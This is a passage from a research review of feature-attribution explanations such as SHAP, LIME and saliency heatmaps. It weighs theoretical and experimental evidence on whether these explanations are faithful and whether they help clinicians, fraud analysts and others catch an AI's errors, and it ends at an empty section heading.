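They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wine origins, credit approvals, chess endings, *E. coli* proteins and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random seeds, and picked 20 test cases. They then moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the real outputs. This gave them the correct answers to two questions. The first was whether raising the feature raised the output on average, which an applicant would ask when looking for a way to reverse a decision. The second was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters to someone checking whether a model uses a feature it should ignore.

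SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on almost all of these tests. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the case) often did much better on the tables, though not reliably. On the images, no method clearly beat guessing. The researchers suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide. All the models were neural networks, so the experiments don't show how often SHAP would mislead people about the tree models that are common in finance.

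SHAP divides the gap between a given output and the average output among the input features. It can do this correctly and still be useless for predicting what a 10% change in a feature would do, so one could object that these tests are unfair to it. But this objection supports the practical conclusion, because the people who read the charts usually want to know what a change would do, and the scores don't measure that.

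What a reader can infer from an attribution depends heavily on how rich the model class is. If the reader knows that a model is linear, the attributions reveal its behavior exactly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) looks for the boundary between models this simple and models about which a reader can infer nothing. It sets a very low bar, counting an explanation as informative if it rules out at least one pattern of outputs on other cases that the reader couldn't already rule out from the output alone.

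SHAP fails even this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores for a case depend on the tree's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can put any finite set of other cases into tiny regions that contain none of those inputs, so its outputs for the other cases can be anything, whatever the SHAP scores are. The same holds for additive models built from such trees, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution perfectly in those models. A reader can learn what an applicant's exact income contributed, but cannot be certain what a slightly higher income would contribute.

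If the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, SHAP becomes informative, because a tree with at most 2ᴷ compartments eventually runs out of them. Every real tree has a limit, but it helps only if someone tells the reader what it is and it is tight enough. A lender that adds up 500 trees of depth 6 could truthfully state a limit of 3,000, since the sum is equivalent to a single tree of at most that depth, but a limit that loose would presumably rule out very little. Günther and colleagues don't yet measure how much an explanation rules out, and they call informativeness necessary but far from sufficient for a useful explanation. They also don't think their results make explanations worthless. Someone exploring data or debugging code can use a chart for leads and check each one, whereas a doctor or an applicant may have to act on it.

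The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they depend only on the model's behavior at the case, not on distant background cases. Over a small enough step, the gradient correctly predicts whether the output will rise or fall, but it doesn't show how small the step has to be. For this reason, Günther and colleagues find that gradients are also uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is smooth. They become informative if the reader also knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

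### Averages over many cases

Analysts often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a whole dataset. If the average is near zero, they conclude that the model doesn't use the feature and drop it. This seems to avoid the problem of the applicant with an average income, since few people have exactly the average value of any feature.

A feature can affect a model's output even if its SHAP score is zero for every case in the data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model with two features whose data all lie on a ring. The output clearly changes with feature 1 around the ring, yet feature 1's SHAP score is zero at every point on it. SHAP fills in absent features with values from other cases, so it also runs the model on points off the ring, where no real case occurs. The paper sets the model's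 outputs at those points so that they cancel feature 1's score on the ring.

Their simple remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores. This produces unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, of the kind that SHAP already feeds to the model. They prove that if a feature's scores are zero on all such combinations, the model's output on them doesn't depend on that feature. If the average score is small, removing the feature makes only a small difference. They also prove a version of this for Kernel SHAP, which holds however poorly Kernel SHAP approximates the true Shapley values.

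A reader can soundly infer from SHAP that a feature hardly matters, but the inference applies to the model as a whole and takes an extra step that ordinary charts omit. This doesn't contradict Günther and colleagues, who show that any finite number of SHAP explanations remains uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. They ask what the reader can exclude with certainty, and a small average doesn't rule out a model that uses the feature in a few rare cases.

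### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out what would happen if a feature changed by changing it and running the model again. In the first example above, the output falls from 0.75 at 1.5 to 0.64 at 1.6, so one extra query corrects the mistake a reader could make from the attribution. To find out whether income matters to the applicant with the average income of 50, the lender can enter 51 and see the score rise by 0.1.

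Checking that a model ignores a feature takes more queries, because the output might be flat at the values tried and jump in between. This check, too, requires a limit on how steep the model can be. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature could ever move the output by more than 1%. The auditor tries random values within that 5% range and reports a problem if any of them moves the output. This never raises a false alarm about a model that ignores the feature, and about a dozen queries will catch more than 90% of the models whose output can move by more than 1%.

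The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels where a hospital's watermark appears on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 queries to reach the same 90%. It would take more if the effect peaked at the very edge of the range, where random values are less likely to land near it. They also prove that no method that works for every model of this kind can do much better. A computer can run a small model 20,000 times quickly, but that many queries may be expensive for an auditor who pays a supplier for each one, and nobody could test every combination of a thousand pixels this way.

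A query shows only how the model responds, and only to the changes an auditor thinks to try. If the score rises when the lender enters a higher income, that doesn't mean earning more would make the applicant more likely to repay.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

All of this assumes that an explanation changes when the model does, which is doubtful for some heatmaps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap). They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output end back to the input, and recomputed the heatmap for the same picture at each stage. In another test, they trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

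A heatmap that describes what the model learned should change drastically in both tests. Heatmaps from plain gradients did, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad regions. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that throws away negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap no matter how many layers were random. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation.

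The researchers found that these pictures looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image and involves no model. A bird's outline seems like a sensible feature for a bird classifier to use, so a viewer could easily mistake the outline for evidence of the classifier's reasons. A radiologist could make the same mistake with a heatmap that traces the edge of a lung.

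Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, and researchers were already arguing about the method. Earlier that year, a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random networks and trained ones produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the comparison had ignored the sign of each pixel's score and had included the black background of handwritten digits. The background makes up nearly 80% of each image, and if the baseline is black, the method gives it a score of zero for any network. When the signs were restored, the correlation between the random and trained networks' scores fell to zero.

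Adebayo and colleagues then reported the results both with and without the scores' signs. The bird's shape stayed visible after several stages of randomization, but the correlation of the signed scores vanished almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies the slope by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the input image remains visible in the attribution map even when the slopes are random. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that this is a problem for people, who see the map but not the numbers.

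Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later criticized the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They noted that the test images usually show one centered object, which even a random network may pick out. They built tasks where the right answer is not a single centered object. In one, each image pairs two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. In the espresso example, it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld still held that an explanation must depend on the model, but considered this requirement too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

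Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic flaw. The test gives a heatmap a higher score the more it changes when layers of the model are randomized, so meaningless random noise scores very well. A faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure, because the layers that are still intact continue to filter out the same parts of the picture, such as the smooth surface of a lake. Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each heatmap marked as important and measured the effect on the model's output. Guided Backpropagation did better here than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomization test. They concluded that nobody should rank methods by the randomization test alone.

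*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) and a longer paper, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), propose two new versions of the weight-randomization test, intended to repair its flaws. One averages heatmaps over many noisy copies of the input to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes once the weights are random, which avoids the similarity measures that noise can distort.

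The original test is still in use, and people still read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to heatmaps from a new image classifier, finds that they change substantially when the weights are random, and takes this as a sign that they highlight what the model really sees. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that heatmaps of pure noise would also have passed. The test is better at exposing bad heatmaps than at confirming good ones. If a heatmap stays the same when the weights are randomized, on a task where trained and untrained networks should look at different things, an overseer has good reason to stop using it.

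## Do people decide better when attributions are added to AI advice?

On average, people who get AI advice with an explanation decide only slightly better than people who get the same advice without one. The average gain from feature attributions is about as small. In the most realistic experiments, which involved professional fraud analysts, researchers found no reliable gain over the model's score alone.

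To find out whether attributions improve decisions, researchers have to compare people who get a model's advice with attributions to people who get the same advice without them, and some studies don't. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly alone, and 80% with a model's prediction and a SHAP chart. The prediction might account for all ten points, so other doctors need to be tested with the prediction but no chart. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* criticizes a 2018 study of five anesthesiologists for lacking this comparison. The anesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model's scores and SHAP explanations than from their own knowledge. But nobody in the study saw the scores alone, so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

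### Pooled experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments in which people chose between fixed options. To make different tasks comparable, Haag divided the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with explained advice scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no support, but only 0.09 higher than people with unexplained advice (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

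If individual scores on a 100-case test have a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.09 means about 0.9 more correct decisions per 100 cases, and an effect of 0.52 means about five. With the smaller effect, if scores follow a bell curve, a random person who sees explanations will outscore a random person who doesn't about 53% of the time. A retailer that reviews a million payments a year might still want the 9,000 extra correct decisions this effect implies, if the explanations didn't slow its analysts down.

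An effect this small is also hard to detect. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. Most experiments are far smaller, which is one reason their results seem to contradict each other.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias by checking, for example, how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. The weaker experiments reported larger benefits:

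| Experiments included | Effect of explained over unexplained advice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | yes |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | no |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | yes |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | yes |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | no |
| Feature attributions only | 0.11 | yes |

The figure for feature attributions is slightly above the average, but the differences between types of explanation were small enough to be due to chance. The figure for attributions also includes experiments at every level of risk, so it may be inflated in the same way.

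The estimate has hardly changed as evidence has accumulated. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled only nine articles and estimated 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, used 14 papers and estimated 0.09, with an interval that still just included zero. The 2026 analysis used 27. Half of the variation between its results was beyond what chance would produce, mostly because of five outliers. Without them, the average was 0.10 and the results were fairly consistent. So explanations usually make little difference, though there are exceptions.

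One of these may be Cau and Spano's (2025) *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, in which 288 people judged eight loan applications with different kinds of help. Feature-based explanations didn't raise accuracy compared with the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the application that would have changed the model's answer, did raise it, although participants found them harder to understand. In Haag's pooled data, however, counterfactual explanations had an average effect of −0.02.

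In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, by 0.23, but better than the person alone, by 0.64. Whether the AI's advice came with an explanation made no significant difference to either result. This is consistent with Haag's finding but is weaker evidence, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks and participants.

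Whether people or the AI were better at the task did matter. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the task was to classify birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The pooled results give little sign that explanations help people who lack that judgment, though these are the people they should help most.

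### Professional fraud analysts

Haag excluded experiments in which the same people work under several conditions, because practice in one condition can affect performance in the next. This rules out three studies of fraud and risk review that are especially relevant here because professional analysts took part. All three have authors from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro worked on each, so their disappointing results shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. Feedzai's interests don't explain those results, since the company would presumably benefit from evidence that explanations work.

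The first two studies used the same three analysts and the online retailer's fraud model described at the start of this report. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues showed the analysts payment details alone, then added the model's risk score, and finally explanations from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree models. The follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (2022, final version 2024), repeated these steps with payments the analysts hadn't seen.

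| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, follow-up | Revenue lost, follow-up | Seconds per payment, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
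| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the 2021 column, analysts did better when explanations were added to the score, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and they still did best without the model. The sample was also unrealistic, because Jesus and colleagues selected payments so that half were fraudulent. Analysts used to much less fraud will probably approve too many payments in such a sample.

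The follow-up used the real fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%. It had 500 payments per condition and let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. It measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the payment's value, and a refused legitimate payment as a loss of 0.8 times its value, to allow for the chance of losing the sale and perhaps the customer.

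Under these conditions, the score alone made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations from any of the three methods did not significantly change accuracy or the amount of revenue lost. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per payment, which matters when there is a queue.

The last two rows are placebos, in which some analysts saw features picked at random or useless ones such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. They noticed that something was wrong and rated the information much lower, but they decided about as well as with the real explanations. This suggests that the content of the real explanations had little influence on the analysts' decisions.

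The analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, and 27% to 36% of the time with a real explanation. The increase was significant for LIME and TreeInterpreter. But the analysts didn't pass significantly fewer cases to senior colleagues.

In interviews, one analyst reported saving time by ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another reported reading and double-checking every explanation. We can't learn much about analysts elsewhere from averages over three people with such different habits, although these three were the organization's entire staff for the job. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. They mainly saw payments the model was unsure about, for which explanations may be least useful.

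### Eight kinds of Shapley value

SHAP scores depend on how the software fills in absent features, so the earlier studies may just have used the wrong version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions in 2026 with 37 participants, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but many of the others knew machine learning well.

The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, personal credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud. Each participant reviewed some cases with different Shapley variants and others with no explanation. The screen layout stayed the same, so only the scores and reason codes differed between variants. The analysis adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience, among other things.

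No variant significantly changed accuracy compared with having no explanation. The odds ratios ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, where 1 means no difference, with four variants above 1 and four below. These estimates are imprecise. If people get 75% of cases right without an explanation, the best variant's ratio of 1.19 corresponds to about 78%, but the data are compatible with anything from roughly 71% to 84%. The study therefore gives no support for any variant, but it couldn't have detected a gain of one point like the one in Haag's analysis.

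Accuracy depended by far the most on the model's score. The further the score was from the truth, the more often people decided wrongly. The analysis found no sign that the professional analysts were more accurate than the other participants.

Several variants raised confidence. The three with the largest increases fill in absent features with average values, values from similar cases, or values that would have changed the model's answer. Their odds ratios were between 1.49 and 1.58. If people had "strong" confidence in 40% of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to 50%.

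Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed that an analyst's confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped. They also see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's output without checking it properly. The worry is reasonable, but their study doesn't demonstrate the risk, because they measured overall accuracy and didn't report separately how often people accepted wrong advice.

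### Quality metrics

Developers usually choose between explanation methods using metrics that a computer can calculate, without testing the explanations on people. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether these metrics predict what people think of the explanations. One common metric tests faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation describes what the model computed. The software removes features from the case one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how quickly the model becomes uncertain. If the ranking is faithful, the model should become uncertain early. A second version adds the features back in the same order. Other metrics measure how stable the attribution scores are when the input changes slightly, and how concentrated they are on a few features.

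None of the metrics tested was associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. The variant with a baseline of zeros did best on the removal test, but participants were more likely to call it confusing than any other variant. The variant that compares a case only with cases that got a particular result did best on the adding-back test and had the most concentrated scores, but participants found it confusing too. Across all variants, more concentrated scores were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to understand. However, the screen always showed the top four features, so participants never saw how short or long the full explanation was.

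The variant that participants found clearest had only average results on most of the metrics. It fills in each absent feature independently of the others, which is the same column shuffling that makes it safe to discard features with low average SHAP scores.

Faithfulness and clarity are different qualities, so it isn't surprising that a test of one fails to predict the other. The metrics are still useful for checking whether an explanation describes the model correctly. But a developer who picks the method with the best scores has no reason to expect analysts to understand its explanations better, let alone make better decisions with them.

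### Learning from feedback

These experiments may underestimate what people could do with more practice. The retailer's analysts normally get regular reports on their performance, including examples of their mistakes, but they got none during the follow-up experiment. An analyst who doesn't learn how cases turned out can't discover, for instance, that the model is usually wrong when the billing email is its main reason.

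Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants received feedback on the correct answers. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30 in favor of the combination of person and AI. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

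This fits the idea that people need to see outcomes before they can tell which reasons to trust. But the positive estimate rests on only 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Many overseers will also have to wait for feedback. A lender may not learn for years whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

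### What average accuracy hides

Most of the results above are averages over all decisions, and an average can rise while oversight gets worse. Take an AI that advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. Suppose that adding an explanation makes people readier to accept its advice, whether it is right or wrong:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 68 (85%) | 76 (95%) |
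| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 6 (30%) |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 82 |

Accuracy rises by four points, and the reviewers now do better than the AI alone, which they didn't before. But they catch 6 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 10, and catching those errors is the main reason to have reviewers. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation was a success.

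This can happen because right advice is more common than wrong advice. If p is the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice that people accept, and r the share of wrong advice that they reject, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

When the AI is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), accepting right advice counts four times as much toward average accuracy as rejecting wrong advice. When the AI is right 95% of the time, it counts 19 times as much, and the same two changes in behavior would raise accuracy by 8.5 points. Average accuracy therefore becomes a weaker measure of whether people catch the AI's errors as the AI improves.

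Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, people who see the explanation reject eight fewer pieces of correct advice but accept four more pieces of wrong advice. The explanation therefore does more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than twice as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

The follow-up fraud study contains a similar warning. The analysts were most accurate with LIME, at 83.2%, but the retailer also lost the most revenue when they used it. They caught 39% of the frauds with LIME, compared with 49% when they saw only the score. These differences were not statistically significant, and missing a fraud isn't the same as missing an error by the model. But accuracy was a poor measure of how well the analysts did their job, since one who approved every payment would have scored about 85%.

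Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than people working with or without its help. In that situation, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI more often is likely to raise their accuracy, even if they understand its reasons no better.

Conversely, an explanation can help people catch more errors without raising their overall accuracy. If people in the example accepted only 75% of the right advice but rejected 90% of the wrong advice, they would catch 18 errors instead of 10 but still make 60 + 18 = 78 correct decisions, as many as without the explanation. Haag's analysis would show no effect here, because it pools only accuracy. To find out whether an explanation helps oversight, researchers have to report acceptance of right advice and rejection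 of wrong advice separately.

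## When do explanations make people accept wrong advice?

Explanations are most likely to make people accept wrong advice when the right answer is unclear and the explanation makes the advice look well reasoned without making it easier to check. In some experiments, however, people caught more of an AI's errors with explanations, apparently because they could see the right answer themselves or because the explanation made the mistake obvious. Often, people accept wrong advice whether or not it comes with an explanation.

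### Reviews and exam questions

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers picked the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence (its estimate of how likely it was to be right), and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that counted most towards the recommendation. No software could produce usable explanations for the LSAT, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones.

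The explanations barely changed overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words were added. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception, because highlighting the words behind the AI's recommendation raised accuracy by 5% in the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes easily and learned to discount the AI. In written accounts of how they worked, 30% of book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of LSAT participants.

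All participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and they could earn a bonus for beating the AI's accuracy. So a lack of feedback or motivation can't explain why they accepted wrong advice. This result fits poorly with the 2026 re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, in which explanations seemed to work better when people got feedback.

Few people used the explanations to check anything. Of the 409 written accounts the researchers classified, 138 mentioned using an explanation and only 17 mentioned using it to test the AI's reasoning. Another 29 people used the highlighted words to skim the text faster.

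Bansal and colleagues also tried to remedy this by highlighting the evidence for both verdicts when the AI's confidence was below its median. On the reviews, the evidence against the AI's verdict appeared for seven of its eight errors. People agreed with the AI less often in these low-confidence cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a model that has learned something wrong. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey. Each was to read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, which gave the patient's symptoms, examination,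 laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each vignette, the clinician judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

The first two vignettes included no AI predictions and served as a baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The ninth included advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

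*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the study, describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to pneumonia, such as areas of low bone density.

| Help from the model | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
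|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, no heatmap | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps recovered 2.3 of them, about a fifth. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have recovered nothing. Even at the top of that range, more than a third of the loss would remain.

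The heatmaps did not make clinicians accept more wrong advice here, but they also did not prevent the harm that the advice caused on its own. With the standard model, clinicians did 1.5 points better with heatmaps than without, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance.

Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients didn't have, according to The Hospitalist, a news site for hospital physicians. Jabbour told the site that the team had expected clinicians to notice the problem, because the heatmaps focused entirely on irrelevant areas. But a heatmap only marks a place on the X-ray. To see the fault, a clinician had to notice that the marked area was bone, realize that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. With a bar chart labeled "age", clinicians could have skipped the first two steps.

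The clinicians were younger than average, with a median age of 34, and were answering a survey, not treating patients. People with more practice reading such explanations might have done better.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people accept wrong advice that comes with an explanation. One is that a system seems more competent when it gives reasons, whatever those reasons are.

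In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (June 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this idea by asking 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They compared people's first judgments with their final answers after seeing the AI's advice. About half the participants also saw SHAP scores. The researchers had altered the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

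On average, each person gave up a right answer for wrong advice 1.0 times, and corrected a wrong answer by following right advice only 0.6 times. In a questionnaire afterwards, people who rated the AI as more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible for the outcome. Those who gave it high ratings for competence and responsibility had more often given up right answers for wrong advice.

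Among people who gave the AI the same competence and responsibility ratings as each other, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But this benefit was smaller than the harm, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent had followed more wrong advice.

This is only weak evidence that explanations cause the problem. The researchers varied only whether people saw SHAP scores. Seeing the scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with each of perceived competence, perceived responsibility and harmful switches. In a sample of 200, a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. People's ratings correlated more strongly with their behavior, but the questionnaire came last, so some people may have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed its advice.

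Other experiments give mixed evidence. In the one by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several Shapley variants raised people's confidence but not their accuracy, as one would expect if explanations mainly reassure people. But the fraud analysts rated the placebo explanations poorly, so merely having an explanation didn't impress them.

### Less searching

An explanation that points to one place can also stop people from looking elsewhere. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld tested this in two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory (*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, 2024). Participants decided whether a mold contained any faulty bars. They always knew whether the AI had classified the mold as faulty, and half the time they also saw highlights on the areas that led to this classification. The researchers tracked their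 eye movements.

The highlights made people faster. People also made fewer errors when the AI had detected the fault and highlighted it correctly, but more errors when the highlight marked an intact area and the fault was somewhere else. Their eye movements suggest they made these extra errors because they spent less time searching the rest of the mold and looked at the real fault less often. Individuals differed a lot, so some inspectors evidently kept searching.

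This is more direct evidence than a questionnaire, because the researchers could see where people looked. It also shows that searching less can lead people to reject correct advice as well as accept wrong advice. For example, if the AI correctly calls a mold faulty but highlights the wrong bar, an inspector who checks only that bar will find nothing wrong and may reject the advice.

### Confirming what people already believe

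People may also use an explanation to support an opinion they already hold. If a doctor suspects pneumonia and the AI wrongly agrees, a heatmap over the lungs could lead the doctor to stop considering other causes.

The evidence for this mechanism is limited, partly because experiments tend to leave out the cases where it would matter most. Matschak and colleagues counted only changes of answer, so they left out people who started with a wrong answer and kept it because the AI agreed. The newer convention for measuring reliance also excludes these cases.

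There is some indirect evidence. In the car-price experiment, seeing SHAP scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with how often people switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice. This could mean that people rarely use explanations to correct themselves, or that they ignored the scores. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, people also often preferred the chart that matched their intuition. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to compare how often people reconsider with and without an explanation when they and the AI have independently made the same mistake.

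### The effort of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, perhaps unconsciously. On this view, overreliance is a choice that designers can influence.

A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, a right answer is worth b to the person, and checking takes effort worth c and always reveals the right answer. Checking then pays if

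(1 − p) × b > c

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking its advice is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues used these two bonuses in one of their experiments, and people accepted wrong advice less often when the bonus was higher. By the same calculation, people have less reason to check as AI improves. At 95% accuracy, checking for the 50-cent bonus is worth only 2.5 cents of effort.

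An explanation can help by making the AI's advice easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze as a highlighted line, which crossed a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

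On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path didn't measurably reduce overreliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50, it did reduce overreliance, and people also became more accurate. Solving a maze that size alone is hard, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier. When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong advice as often as they did with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version.

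The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations by letting them give up part of their pay for an easier version of the task. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for the highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted path than for the written directions. This supports the idea that people notice how much effort an explanation saves them.

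These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the highlighted path, unlike a feature attribution, contains everything a person needs to check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that SHAP scores give only a rough idea of how a model reached its output and don't necessarily show whether the output is right. A fraud analyst who learns that the billing email raised the risk score still has to investigate the customer, so c hardly changes. Similarly, judging a written argument in the LSAT experiment took much the same reasoning as answering the question, and almost nobody reported using the arguments to check the AI.

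### Easy and hard decisions

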